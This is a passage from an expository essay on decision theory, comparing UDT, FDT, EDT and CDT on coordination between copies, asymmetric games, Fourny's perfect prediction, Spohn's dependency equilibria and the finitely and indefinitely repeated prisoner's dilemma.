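UDT 1.0 could still work in the coin example if the agent believed that her two outputs always match. In 2010, Wei Dai found a case where that belief doesn't help. An experimenter copies an agent and labels the copies 1 and 2. Each sees her own label and chooses A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing otherwise.

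If copy 1 thinks that her choosing A implies that copy 2 chooses A, then by symmetry her choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and she expects $0 either way. If she instead thinks that their choices are always opposite, she expects $10 either way. She is indifferent in both cases, so she might as well choose A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

Under UDT 1.1, each copy first compares the four policies without considering her label. Two of them, "A if 1, B if 2" and "B if 1, A if 2", earn the money. The copies run the same program, so they break the tie in the same way. Each then looks up the action that the chosen policy assigns to her label. If they were different programs that listed the policies in different orders, they might break the tie differently and fail.

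A more formal description shows that UDT 1.0 can be made to succeed here. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) represents the agent's beliefs by a function *M*, which Dai called the agent's mathematical intuition. For an input *X* and an output *Y*, *M*(*X*, *Y*, *H*) is the probability that the world will have history *H* if the agent returns *Y* on receiving *X*. UDT 1.0 picks the output with the highest sum of *M*(*X*, *Y*, *H*) × *U*(*H*) over all histories, where *U*(*H*) is the utility of *H*. In UDT 1.1, *M* takes a whole policy in place of *X* and *Y*.

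This definition does not require *M* to treat the two copies symmetrically. Suppose that according to *M*, copy 2 chooses B whatever copy 1 does, and copy 1 chooses A whatever copy 2 does. Copy 1 then expects $10 from A and nothing from B, and copy 2 expects the reverse, so they choose A and B and collect the money. But whoever wrote *M* had already solved the problem and put the solution into the agent's beliefs, whereas UDT 1.1 finds the solution itself.

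### The connection with Nash equilibria

In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing her own choice alone. The idea also applies to a single agent, if we treat the versions of her that make different observations as separate players. Since an updateless agent values every branch by its prior probability, whichever one she finds herself in, all these players have the same payoff. (If she updated, each would care only about her own branch.)

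In the coin example, the two players are the agent who sees heads and the agent who sees tails. It is a Nash equilibrium for both to ask for $10 or for both to ask for $20, because a player who changed her answer alone would reduce the payment to zero. An agent who follows UDT 1.0 and takes her other outputs as fixed can get stuck in the worse equilibrium. UDT 1.1 picks the best policy overall, which is always a Nash equilibrium when all players have the same payoff, because no player can raise the payoff above its maximum.

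UDT 1.1 can matter even when there is only one equilibrium, so it is more than a rule for selecting among equilibria. Suppose an experimenter tells each of two copies which of two buttons to press, and may give them different instructions. If both obey, each gets $500. If only one obeys, each gets $100, and if neither does, they get nothing. Obeying is better whatever the other does, so there is only one equilibrium. But in some versions of UDT, an agent acts only on consequences she can prove. Under UDT 1.0, a copy told to press button 1 would look for a proof of what she gets if everyone with that instruction obeys it. She may not find one, because the answer also depends on what a copy told to press button 2 would do. Under UDT 1.1, she can prove what she gets if every copy obeys every instruction. An agent who reasons with probabilities would obey under UDT 1.0 as well, unless she thought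 that obeying made the other much more likely to disobey.

Comparing whole policies takes a lot of computation. An agent who sees *n* yes-or-no signals before making one yes-or-no choice could see 2^*n* combinations of signals, so she has 2^(2^*n*) policies. With five signals, that is more than four billion. UDT 1.1 is therefore better understood as a standard for the right answer than as a method anyone could use on a large problem.

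### Whether FDT needs the same correction

FDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares define it, has the same fault as UDT 1.0. An agent who has observed *x* imagines setting FDT's output on the input *x*. If she had observed *y*, she would have imagined setting its output on *y*, which is a separate variable in her model of the world.

Suppose two copies play the running game, but one learns that she is the guard and the other that she is the inmate, and the guard receives a bonus of 1 whatever happens. The bonus shouldn't affect anyone's choice. But FDT's output for guards and its output for inmates are now different variables, and neither determines the other, since a procedure can return different acts for different roles without contradiction. When the guard imagines changing her output, the inmate's stays fixed, so the guard defects. The inmate reasons the same way and defects too. They end up with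 1 and 0, when they could have had 2 and 1 by cooperating.

Positing a deeper computation that determines both outputs doesn't help if the agent still intervenes on the output for her own role. In the kind of causal model that FDT uses, intervening on a variable cuts it off from whatever normally determines it, so the change can't affect the deeper computation and, through it, the other player.

Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses a policy, and that version avoids the problem. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* similarly suggests that the agent can be updateless about which side of the game she is on and adopt the policy of cooperating in either role. So the objection is sound against the published equation, but not against the theory Yudkowsky and Soares intended.

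People have also disagreed about how often the difference matters. Yudkowsky and Soares thought it mattered only in certain dilemmas with several agents. But suppose someone wakes in a room that is either red or blue and must press one of two buttons. A predictor works out which button she would have pressed in a room of the other colour, and pays her $100 if she presses a different one. Only one person is choosing, but she still needs a policy, such as "A in red, B in blue". Defenders of the original claim can say that the predictor's model of her counts as a second agent, but this seems to be mostly a disagreement about words. Either way, she has to coordinate with a version of herself who sees a different colour, and the published equation doesn't ensure that she will.

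### Players with different payoffs

In all these cases, the players have the same goal or would be in the same position if they swapped roles. Suppose instead that the first player chooses *x* and the second chooses *y*, where each is either 0 or 1. The first player gets 9*y* − *x*, and the second gets 10*x* − *y*.

| | *y* = 1 | *y* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| ***x* = 1** | 8, 9 | −1, 10 |
| ***x* = 0** | 9, −1 | 0, 0 |

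This is still a prisoner's dilemma. Choosing 1 lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 9 or 10. It seems obvious that both should choose 1, but "choose as your counterpart will" no longer establishes this, because Hofstadter's argument covers only players in the same position, and these two are not. To predict the second player's choice, the first player has to solve the second's problem, which includes predicting the first's choice. In a symmetric game, she can escape this circle because both problems have the same answer.

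The advice also depends on how we name the options. If we swapped the second player's labels, so that 0 meant paying and 1 meant keeping, then whenever both players chose the same number, exactly one of them would pay. They would then disagree about which number to choose. Tohmé and Viglizzo give another unequal game in which both players get 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing if both choose *a*. The best matching outcome is therefore for both to choose *b*, but both would get 2 if the first chose *b* and the second chose *a*.

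An EDT agent will pay if the players' choices are sufficiently dependent, even if their positions are not identical. The first player should pay if her dependence *r* is more than 1/9, and the second if hers is more than 1/10. These thresholds are much lower than the 1/2 in the original running game, but they differ, so if each player put *r* at 0.105, the second would pay and the first wouldn't. Players who could follow each other's reasoning would foresee this and have less reason to think their choices are dependent.

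Once players can randomise, they must also decide how much each should contribute. Suppose the second player always pays and the first pays half the time. The first then averages 8.5 and the second averages 4. No other plan would make one of them better off without making the other worse off. The first player prefers this plan to one that gives them 8 and 9 respectively, while the second would prefer a plan skewed in the second player's favour. Such lopsided plans also exist in the original game, but the players there are symmetric, so there is no reason to favour either of them.

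Citing the philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi, *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* suggests that players can restore symmetry by each choosing as if she didn't yet know her role. If both roles are equally likely, she pays in both, because that policy is worth 8.5 on average, compared with 4.5 for paying only as the first player, 4 for paying only as the second, and nothing for never paying.

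This argument works well for two copies who were assigned roles at random, but it is much weaker for two agents who have always had different values, because neither ever had a chance of being the other. The calculation also adds one agent's payoffs to another's, and no fact about either agent determines the exchange rate. If one unit of the second player's payoff counted for more than nine units of the first player's, the best policy would be for only the first player to pay.

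### When the players want different outcomes

The problem is harder when several outcomes are efficient and the players rank them differently. In a standard example, two people want to spend the evening together but can't communicate. If both go to the boxing match, the first gets 2 and the second gets 1. If both go to the ballet, these payoffs are reversed. If they go to different places, both get nothing.

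Tohmé and Viglizzo show that this game has no superrational solution, because the players prefer different matching outcomes. Having both players randomize with the same probability doesn't help. If each goes to the boxing with probability *p*, the first player expects a payoff of 3*p*² − 2*p* + 1 and the second expects 3*p*² − 4*p* + 2. The first player does best when *p* is 1 and the second when *p* is 0. Tohmé and Viglizzo give the best values as 1/3 and 2/3, which are actually the worst, but their conclusion still holds because the players want different values of *p*.

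We can make the game symmetric by renaming the options "my favourite" and "your favourite". If both players pick their own favourite, or both pick the other's, they miss each other. If both must use the same probabilities, the best they can do is choose each option with probability 1/2, which gives them an even chance of meeting and an average payoff of 0.75 each. Either player would do better by choosing the other's favourite, if the other knew she would.

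Dai had hoped that agents who pursued their own goals and took account of the logical links between their choices would arrive at a fair outcome. The case of the two labelled copies made him doubt this. If logical links can't always coordinate two copies who want the same thing, he thought, they may not be enough for agents with different preferences. Such agents may instead need an explicit rule for combining what they want.

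### Fourny's perfect prediction

Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, proposed a way to extend superrationality to unequal players without such a rule. He assumes that every player is rational and correctly foresees the outcome, and that both would still have been true if anyone had chosen differently.

Fourny uses these assumptions to derive a procedure for eliminating outcomes. Each of a player's options has a worst possible outcome, and the best of these is what she can guarantee herself. The procedure deletes every outcome that gives any player less than her guarantee, since a player who foresaw getting less would not play her part in that outcome. It then recalculates the guarantees using only the remaining outcomes, and repeats until it can delete nothing more. If one outcome is left, Fourny calls it the perfectly transparent equilibrium.

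In the running game, a player who defects is sure of at least 0, while one who cooperates could get −1. The first round of elimination therefore removes both outcomes in which only one player cooperates. A player who cooperates is now sure of 1, because the other player can no longer respond by defecting. Mutual defection gives her only 0, so the second round removes it, leaving mutual cooperation. The procedure doesn't rely on the players being alike, so it works the same way on the unequal game above, where it leaves payoffs of 8 and 9.

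Fourny proves that a game has at most one such equilibrium, and that no other outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off. In one of his examples, the Nash equilibrium gives the players 5 and 6, and his procedure gives them 6 and 8. He tested about 12 million games with three options per player, and about 9 million had an equilibrium of his kind.

The remaining quarter include the kind of game in which players most need help. The procedure requires that no player be indifferent between any two outcomes, so to apply it to the boxing and ballet game, we have to suppose that each player slightly prefers one of the two ways of missing each other. Whichever they prefer, the procedure first eliminates both of those outcomes. The first player can then guarantee herself 2 by going to the boxing, and the second can guarantee herself 2 by going to the ballet. No outcome gives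 both players 2, so the procedure eliminates every outcome. It also eliminates every outcome in chicken, whereas under Hofstadter's method both drivers swerve. Because the procedure doesn't allow randomising, it has no answer to the Platonia dilemma either.

Its assumptions are also very strong. Fourny points out that players only need to believe them, but a player who does and meets an ordinary defector in the running game will cooperate and lose 1. Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass, whose work he discusses, assume less. In their theory, a player believes that the others would still be rational if she chose differently, but not that they would foresee her choice. They rule out an option only if its best result is worse than the worst result of some other option. In the running game, cooperating can yield as much as 1 and defecting as little as 0, so they rule out neither. Fourny's case for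 cooperation therefore depends on perfect foresight, the assumption that is hardest to satisfy.

### Spohn's dependency equilibria

The dependency equilibria that Treutlein used come from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, who took a more permissive approach than Fourny. Spohn (2003), in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, starts from a joint probability distribution over what both players do. Each player calculates her expected payoff conditional on each of her options. The distribution is a dependency equilibrium if every option a player might take gives her the highest conditional expected payoff. Conditional probabilities are undefined for options with probability zero, so Spohn treats the distribution as the limit of a sequence of distributions in which every option has a positive probability.

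Mutual cooperation in the running game qualifies if a player who defected would expect the other to have defected too. Mutual defection also qualifies if a player who cooperated would expect the other to have defected anyway. In other equilibria, each player might do either. The two options must then have equal conditional payoffs, which happens when *r* is exactly 1/2. For example, suppose both players cooperate with probability 3/8, both defect with probability 3/8, and each outcome in which only one cooperates has probability 1/8. A player who cooperates then expects the other to cooperate with probability 3/4, and a player who defects expects the other to cooperate with probability 1/4. Her expected payoff is 1/2 either way. For any value between 0 and 1, some distribution of this sort gives both players that expected payoff.

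So Spohn's concept permits cooperation but doesn't require it. It describes which sets of beliefs are consistent with everyone's choosing well by EDT's standard, but not how players come to hold those beliefs. In the boxing and ballet game, which Spohn calls Bach or Stravinsky, meeting at either place is a dependency equilibrium. So is a family of less reliable arrangements that give both players the same payoff, somewhere between 0 and 1.

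| | What a player supposes about the other if she chose differently | Game with payoffs 9*y* − *x* and 10*x* − *y* | Boxing and ballet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | The other's choice would be the same as before | Neither pays | Either place, or a random mixture worth 2/3 each |
| Hofstadter | The other would have made the same change | Does not apply, as the players are in different positions | No solution |
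| Fourny | The other would have foreseen it and responded rationally | Both pay | No solution |
| Spohn | Whatever the joint probabilities imply | Both pay, neither pays, or a mixture | Either place, or a mixture worth up to 1 each |

Spohn at first dismissed these equilibria. When he thought of them in 1982, they seemed to require each player's act to cause the other's, which is impossible. He later concluded that the dependence could come from a common cause. An agent's beliefs and desires cause her act, and they may also be causally entangled with the other player's beliefs and desires. In a causal diagram that includes only the two acts, each seems to influence the other, but this loop disappears when we add the states of mind behind them. He argued that even a causal decision theorist could then regard cooperation as rational, provided that she included her own decision-making in her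 causal model. This was a considerable change of mind, as he had defended taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem since 1978.

His standard can also rule out a fair compromise. Suppose the two people let a public coin decide between the boxing and the ballet. Each averages 1.5, and neither can gain by going alone to the other place. This is a correlated equilibrium, a concept introduced by Robert Aumann. But it isn't a dependency equilibrium if we look only at where the players go. The first player expects 2 conditional on going to the boxing and 1 conditional on going to the ballet, so by Spohn's standard she should never go to the ballet. This problem goes away if the players choose policies before the coin lands. "Boxing on heads, ballet on tails" is then a single option worth 1.5 to each of them, and both following it is a dependency equilibrium as long as each thinks they would probably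 miss each other if she picked another policy.

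## Playing the same game for many rounds

Suppose the two players play the running game for 100 rounds. After each round, both see what the other did, and each cares only about her own total. If both always pay, they get 100 each. A payment in one round can affect what the other player does in the next, so even a CDT agent might have a reason to pay. But there is a well-known argument that CDT agents will never pay if both know that round 100 is the last.

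### Backward induction

The argument works backward from round 100. No round follows it, so players who use CDT defect, as they would in the single-round game. In round 99, each player knows that both will defect in round 100. Paying in round 99 can't change that, so she defects in round 99 too. The same reasoning applies to round 98 and every earlier round, so both players defect throughout and finish with 0.

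Game theorists call this backward induction. Lindgren and Verendel (2013), in *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, illustrate it with plans of the form "cooperate through round *k* as long as the other does, then defect". If both players plan to cooperate through round 100, each gets 100. If one stops after round 99 instead, she gets 2 in the last round, for a total of 101, and the other gets 98. If the other also plans to stop after round 99, she does better to stop after round 98, which gives her 100 rather than 99. Stopping one round before the other player always gains 1 over stopping at the same time, so two players who each try to stop first end up never cooperating.

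In *Iterated prisoner dilemmas*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives a shorter argument for defecting. He takes a payoff to include everything a player cares about. If each round is a true prisoner's dilemma in that sense, defecting is better whatever the other player does and whatever happens later, so a rational player defects in all 100 rounds. She doesn't have to reason back from the end or assume that the other player is rational.

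Schwarz doesn't apply this argument to players who want the largest total, and he thinks it is a mistake to describe their situation as a series of prisoner's dilemmas. Suppose the other player follows tit for tat, paying in the first round and then copying the opponent's previous move. In the running game, someone who pays for 99 rounds and defects in the last gets 101 against this opponent, while someone who always defects gets 2. (With the sums in Schwarz's own example, the totals are $1,005 and $510.) So defecting in round 1 isn't better against every opponent. He is right, and the simple case for defecting in a single round therefore applies only to the last of the 100 rounds. The case for defecting in the earlier rounds also needs backward induction.

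### Responding to unexpected cooperation

Backward induction relies on what the players know about each other, and the game theorist Ken Binmore questioned this part of the argument in 1987. If the other player pays in round 1, which according to the argument no rational player would do, they evidently don't reason as the argument assumes, and it might be worth cooperating with them for a while. Binmore concluded that rational players would not necessarily keep to the backward-induction plan after such a surprise.

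Robert Aumann replied with a proof that if the players' rationality is common knowledge from the start, so that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on, they will follow the backward-induction path. Aumann and Binmore can both be right, because Aumann's theorem implies that the surprise won't happen and Binmore asks what a player should do if it does. But Binmore's question still matters for Aumann's theorem, since a player who decides not to pay in round 1 must have some view of what would follow if she did. In *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, Balkenborg and Winter showed that, in games where players move in turn and see every earlier move, backward induction requires each player to know only that the players will be rational at later decision points, not that they were rational at earlier ones. A surprising payment therefore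 undermines the argument only if it makes a player doubt that the other will be rational from then on, which seems a natural thing to doubt.

In a long game, a CDT agent can have reason to pay at first even if she is almost certain that the other player will always defect. Suppose she thinks the other player either always defects or pays until the opponent defects and then defects forever. If she defects from the start, she gets at most 2. If she opens by paying, she loses 1 to the constant defector, but against the other type she can pay through round 99, defect in round 100, and collect 101. Paying first is better if she gives the more cooperative type a probability above 1 in 100. This may partly explain why people in laboratory experiments often cooperate early in such games and stop near the end.

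Doubts of this kind explain cooperation between players who suspect each other of being less than rational. Some writers find this explanation unsatisfying because it implies that players certain of each other's rationality would do far worse. Yudkowsky's *The Truly Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008) imagines humanity playing 100 rounds against a machine that values only paperclips, and asks whether it is really rational for both to defect every time. Yudkowsky thought it inconsistent to accept defection in a single round and then look for excuses to reject it over 100. He rejected it in both cases, and said he would cooperate in every round with a machine that he expected to take only one box in a version of Newcomb's problem where he was the predictor.

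### Spohn's two answers

Spohn took longer to reach a similar position. He thought backward induction was valid but its conclusion absurd. In *A Rationalization of Cooperation in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, he called it a scandal that there was no fully rational case for cooperating, and he tried to provide one while still accepting that players should defect when the game is played only once.

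He first explained why the obvious argument for paying fails. A player might pay in round 1 in the hope of making the other likelier to pay in round 2. But the other would pay in round 2 only in the hope of making her likelier to pay in round 3. The same reasoning applies to each later round until round 100, when both know there is no later round to influence. Supposing that the players' later choices are correlated doesn't help either. When round 2 arrives, a CDT agent will treat the other's move in that round as independent of her own. Her choice could vary with the other's only if both depended on beliefs about correlations in still later rounds, and those beliefs also fail in the last round.

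Spohn's solution was to let the players' values change. He compared a player to someone invited to a dinner party who knows that by the end of the evening he will be drunk and will think it safe to drive home. He trusts his sober judgement more, so he takes a taxi there and back. A player can similarly foresee rounds in which the two choices will seem independent to her, although they seem correlated now. If she considers her present point of view superior, Spohn argued, she should come to attach extra value to paying in those rounds, enough to make up for the correlation she will no longer see.

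This has the same effect as an outside authority that rewards cooperation, except that the players are supposed to change their own payoffs by reasoning. It is hard to see why someone who cares only about her total should start to care about something else because it would be convenient. Spohn later withdrew the proposal, saying he no longer saw how to work it out.

By the time he wrote about dependency equilibria, Spohn had decided that the error lay in the single round. If it is rational to cooperate there, it is rational to cooperate in round 100. The players then know in round 99 that both will cooperate in the last round whatever happens, so they treat round 99 as a single round and cooperate. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Backward induction extends whatever is right in the last round to all 100, so it leads to cooperation as readily as to defection. Spohn admitted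 that this was far from a full theory of the repeated game. But it does show that anyone who accepts backward induction and wants to avoid 100 rounds of defection has to dispute that defection is rational in round 100.

### Two copies with one policy

For exact copies, the case for cooperating in round 100 is the same as in a single round. Suppose both follow the same policy, without randomising. In round 1 neither has seen anything, so they make the same move. In round 2 each remembers making that move and seeing the other make it, so they again have the same information and make the same move. This continues for all 100 rounds. Each player therefore gets 1 for every round in which they pay and 0 for every other round, so the best policy is to pay every time.

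| First player's plan | Second player's plan | First player's total | Second player's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | Always pay | 100 | 100 |
| Defect only in round 100 | Defect only in round 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Defect only in round 100 | Always pay | 101 | 98 |
| Always defect | Always defect | 0 | 0 |

Copies can't get the 101 in the third row, which is what makes defecting at the end look attractive. If one concludes after 99 rounds of cooperation that it is now safe to defect, so does the other, and each loses the 1 she would have got if both had cooperated.

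An agent who chooses round by round does the same thing as one who compares whole policies. When an EDT agent reaches round 100 against an exact copy, she has seen the copy's first 99 moves but not its next one. That move will match hers, so paying is worth 1 and defecting 0. TDT gives the same answer because both players run the same computation on the same history. A CDT agent treats her copy's move as fixed in every round, so two CDT agents defect throughout, even though each could predict the other perfectly.

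None of this requires a player in round 100 to suppose that her choice has any bearing on the first 99 rounds. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2015) makes the stronger claim that a later choice does have a bearing on earlier ones, in games where the players take turns. In one example, which has the payoffs of the running game, Peter decides whether to pay, and if he does, Mary sees it and decides whether to pay in return. By backward induction, Mary would keep her money, so Peter doesn't pay and both get 0. Fourny and his coauthors point out that this assumes Peter would have made the same move whatever Mary was going to do. If Mary believes instead that Peter would have foreseen her refusal and kept his own money, she has a reason to pay, and both get 1. Fourny and his coauthors don't think that Mary causes Peter's earlier move, only that it would have been different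 if hers had been.

Once Peter has paid, an EDT agent in Mary's place who has seen him do so keeps her money, while a UDT agent facing a copy pays in return, as in the game where a coin decides who moves first. The theories that recommend cooperation therefore disagree when the players alternate moves, though they agree over 100 simultaneous rounds between exact copies.

### An uncertain end

Repetition gives CDT agents a reason to cooperate if they don't know which round is the last. Suppose that after every round there is a probability δ that another follows. A player who gets 1 in every round can then expect a total of

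1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ)

which is also the average number of rounds in a game. If δ is 0.9, for example, a game lasts ten rounds on average.

Suppose each player pays until somebody defects, and then defects for ever. A player who keeps paying can expect a total of 1/(1 − δ). If she defects now, she gets 2 in this round and 0 in every later one. So paying is at least as good for her if 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, that is, if δ ≥ 1/2. At δ = 1/2, games last two rounds on average and the two options are worth the same. The comparison is the same in every later round, so a player who has a reason to pay now will still have it then. The threat to defect for ever is also credible, because defecting is the best reply to a player who will always defect.

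If paying costs *c* and gives the other player *b*, the condition becomes δ ≥ *c*/*b*. A CDT agent can therefore cooperate if another round is likely enough, and the threshold is the same one that *r* must reach for an EDT agent to cooperate in a single round. Tit for tat leads to the same condition on δ in this game, even though it resumes cooperation after the other player does.

Whether players can cooperate in equilibrium in a repeated prisoner's dilemma depends on their beliefs about when the game will end, not on the actual number of rounds. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models played this game. Every game stopped after 15 rounds, but the models saw only the number of the current round. If the models had all known that round 15 was the last, mutual defection throughout would have been the only subgame-perfect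 equilibrium, the only pair of plans that remain best replies to each other after every possible history. Players who don't know which round is the last, and who think another round is likely enough, can cooperate in equilibrium.

Spohn objected that real players always know some upper limit on the number of rounds. Nobody expects to play more than, say, a million rounds in a lifetime, and a known maximum is enough to start backward induction. He is formally correct. With δ at 0.9, the chance that a game continues beyond 200 rounds is less than one in a billion. Yet if both players rule that possibility out completely, and each knows how the other will reason, they should defect in round 200 if they get there, and therefore in round 199, and so on back to round 1. A theory of ideal agents is fragile if it makes cooperation depend on such a remote possibility, though real players are unlikely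 to reason back through 200 rounds.

Spohn also reports the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld's suggestion that whether the game continues could depend on whether the players have cooperated. If a single defection ends the running game, a CDT agent faces the same choice as under permanent punishment, because not playing and mutual defection are both worth 0. Spohn thought the idea might work even with an upper limit on the number of rounds. It would not work in this version of the running game, because both players would defect in the last permitted round. That round would then be worth nothing, so neither player would cooperate in the round before to reach it.

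### The folk theorem

Permanent punishment can enforce many outcomes besides equal cooperation. According to the folk theorem, almost any division of the gains can be an equilibrium if δ is close enough to 1. The players follow a pattern of moves that gives each of them, on average, more than she could guarantee herself alone. If either departs from it, the other holds her to that guaranteed minimum from then on. In the running game, the minimum is 0, which a player can guarantee herself by always defecting.

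*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* mentions an equilibrium in which one player cooperates 70% of the time and the other always does. In the running game, the first player averages 1.3 a round and the second averages 0.4. The second would get 0 a round after defecting, so she keeps cooperating if δ is high enough. It is also an equilibrium for both players to always defect.

The theorem doesn't show which of these equilibria the players should choose, and a mistake can greatly reduce their payoffs, because players following plans from different equilibria usually fail to cooperate. Suppose one player intends to pay in seven rounds out of ten and meets someone who expects payment every time and punishes any refusal forever. The first planned refusal starts the punishment, and both get 0 from then on, although each plan would have worked well with a partner who had matching expectations.

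Conditioning on one's own choice doesn't remove the difficulty, because evidential reasoners still have a large set of equilibria even in a single round. This follows from Treutlein's theorem about dependency equilibria, which he describes as a generalisation of a folk theorem proved by Spohn. Exact copies are better off because they always make the same move after the same history, which rules out unequal arrangements. The best equal arrangement is to pay in every round.

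### Combining the two reasons

An EDT agent can have two reasons to cooperate. Defecting would be evidence that the other player is defecting now, and it would also cause the other player to defect later. Together these reasons can be sufficient even if neither is sufficient alone. The following calculation illustrates this under simple assumptions and is not a published theorem.

Suppose the other player is certain to pay if the first player does. The chance that the other pays when the first defects is then 1 − *r*. Suppose also that both players punish any defection forever, even if both defect in the same round, and that *r* and δ stay constant until someone defects.

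If she always pays, she expects 1/(1 − δ), as before. If she defects now, she gets 2 with probability 1 − *r* and nothing otherwise, and nothing in any later round, so defecting is worth 2(1 − *r*). Paying is at least as good when

1/(1 − δ) ≥ 2(1 − *r*)

or, rearranged,

(1 − δ)(1 − *r*) ≤ 1/2

With no later rounds, δ is 0 and *r* must be at least 1/2, as in the single-round game. With no dependence, *r* is 0 and δ must be at least 1/2.

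| Continuation probability (δ) | Lowest *r* at which paying is as good as defecting |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.38 |
| 0.3 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0 |

When δ and *r* are both 0.3, neither is close to its own threshold, but the product is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the player pays. She expects about 1.43 from paying and 1.40 from defecting.

A margin this narrow depends heavily on the assumptions. One is that the other player always pays when she does. If the other pays only 90% of the time when she does, and a failure to pay starts the punishment, then with δ and *r* still at 0.3 paying is worth about 1.10 and defecting 1.20. She would need an *r* of about 0.35 to make up the difference. The result also depends on punishing joint defections. If the players went back to cooperating after a round in which both defected, defecting would be worth about 1.53, because she would lose less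 when the other defected with her. The least realistic assumption is that *r* stays the same while the players watch each other.

### What a record of play does to dependence

As a player learns how the other behaves, her own next move gives her less new evidence about what the other will do. Oesterheld sums this up as "lack of knowledge is evidential power". The decline can be very fast. In the earlier example, two equally large groups cooperate at rates of 90% and 10%. If each member cooperates at her group's rate, independently in every round, two players who know only that they share a group start with an *r* of 0.64.

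If both pay in round 1, they have two pieces of evidence about the group. The chance of this happening is 0.81 in the generous group and 0.01 in the other, so each player is now almost 99% sure that the group is generous. If she pays in round 2, she expects the other to pay with probability 0.90. If she defects, she will be a little less sure about the group, but the probability is still 0.82. So a single round has reduced *r* from 0.64 to 0.08, and after another round of mutual payment it is about 0.001. (If one had paid and the other defected in round 1, the two pieces of evidence would have cancelled out and *r* would still be 0.64.)

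A player who foresees this can't use the combined condition as it stands, because the two reasons to cooperate combine only if the dependence lasts. Suppose δ and *r* are both 0.3 at the start, but after round 1 she will know enough about the other player for *r* to be close to 0. From round 2 onwards, only the threat of punishment could sustain cooperation, and a δ of 0.3 is too low for that, so both players will defect. Round 1 is then equivalent to a single-round game, and an *r* of 0.3 is too low to sustain cooperation there either.

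Meulemans and colleagues give a general account of why it may not. The agents in their theory consider many possible universes, each of which specifies what every player would do after every history. Within any one universe, the players choose independently in each round. An agent can therefore learn about another's move from her own only by learning which universe she is in. If she is already nearly sure of that, her own move usually adds little.

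Exact copies are an exception. A player who believes she faces one considers no universe in which she defects and her copy pays. However many payments she has seen, defecting would show that her copy is defecting too, so *r* is still 1 in round 100. But she has never defected, so nothing in the record confirms this. The agents described by Meulemans and colleagues come to predict accurately what they will see, provided they gave the true universe some probability at the start. Their beliefs about moves they never make can stay wrong forever, because no observation contradicts them. The player would see the same ninety-nine rounds of mutual payment if the other player were a copy, a permanent punisher, or someone who pays whatever happens. Yet defecting in round 100 would give her 0 against the copy and 2 against either of the others. Her reason to pay has to come from what she knew about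 the other player before they started, such as that both run the same program.

### One mistake between copies

Even when players know they are copies, a mistake can end the dependence between their choices. They make the same choice because they have the same information, and a mistake by one of them gives them different memories. *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the related point that copies existing at different times are true copies only with respect to what the later one hasn't yet observed.

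A two-round game is enough to show the problem. Suppose two copies both mean to pay in round 1, but each has an independent 1% chance of accidentally failing to. Both then see what happened and play round 2, in which there are no accidents. The chance that exactly one of them slips is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 1.98%. If so, one player remembers paying and getting nothing, while the other remembers slipping and getting 2. There are then four possibilities for round 2.

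| Who pays in round 2 | Result for the one who paid in round 1 | Result for the one who slipped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the one who slipped | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Only the one who paid in round 1 | −1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent following UDT 1.1 chooses her policy before round 1, when she is equally likely to be either of these players. She therefore picks the policy with the highest average, which is to pay in round 2 whatever happened in round 1. She expects 0.99 from the first round and 1 from the second, for a total of 1.99. She keeps to the policy even after a mismatch.

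An agent who updates on the mismatch asks what her copy will do now that its memories differ from hers. If she follows EDT, she pays only if *r* is still above 1/2. It may be, if she thinks the slip makes no difference to how either of them reasons. But if she suspects that someone who has just lost 1 will think differently from someone who has just gained 2, *r* may fall below 1/2. She then defects, and so does the copy if it thinks the same way. An FDT agent who intervenes only on her own output defects, as the guard and the inmate did, because the two copies' memories are now different inputs. If the copies also learn from experience, their programs may come to differ too. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* raises this further difficulty about agents who are similar but not identical.

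Agents who defect after a mismatch expect about 1.97 over the two rounds, only 0.02 less than agents who keep their policy, because mismatches are rare. The loss is much greater in a long game. Suppose accidents are equally likely in each of 100 rounds, and agents who update defect forever after the first mismatch. They expect a total of about 43, compared with 99 for agents who keep intending to pay.

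The UDT agent can keep her original policy and still respond to the mismatch, because the policy can specify what to do about it. Suppose there is a small probability *h*, before the game starts, that the other player is not a copy but someone who always defects. The agent must decide whether her policy should include a rule to pay in round 2 when the other player failed to pay in round 1. If the other player is a copy, under this rule she loses 1 when the copy slips and gains 2 when she slips, and the two are equally likely. If the other player always defects, she loses 1 whenever she pays in round 1. With a 1% chance of a slip, the rule is worth having only if (1 − *h*) × 0.01 is at least *h*, so *h* can be no higher than about 0.99%.

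If *h* is higher, say 5%, the best policy is tit for tat, which means paying in round 1 and then doing whatever the other player did in the previous round. An agent who updates would also defect after the other player fails to pay, since she now thinks there is only a 16% chance that she is playing a copy. The updating agent and the UDT agent act differently after a round in which they slipped and the other player paid. Each then knows that the other player is a copy, and that it is about to defect if it follows tit for tat. An agent who updates on this has no reason to pay. The UDT agent pays and loses 1, because by the same rule her copy would have paid her 2 if it had slipped instead.

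## Deals with a predictor, once and many times

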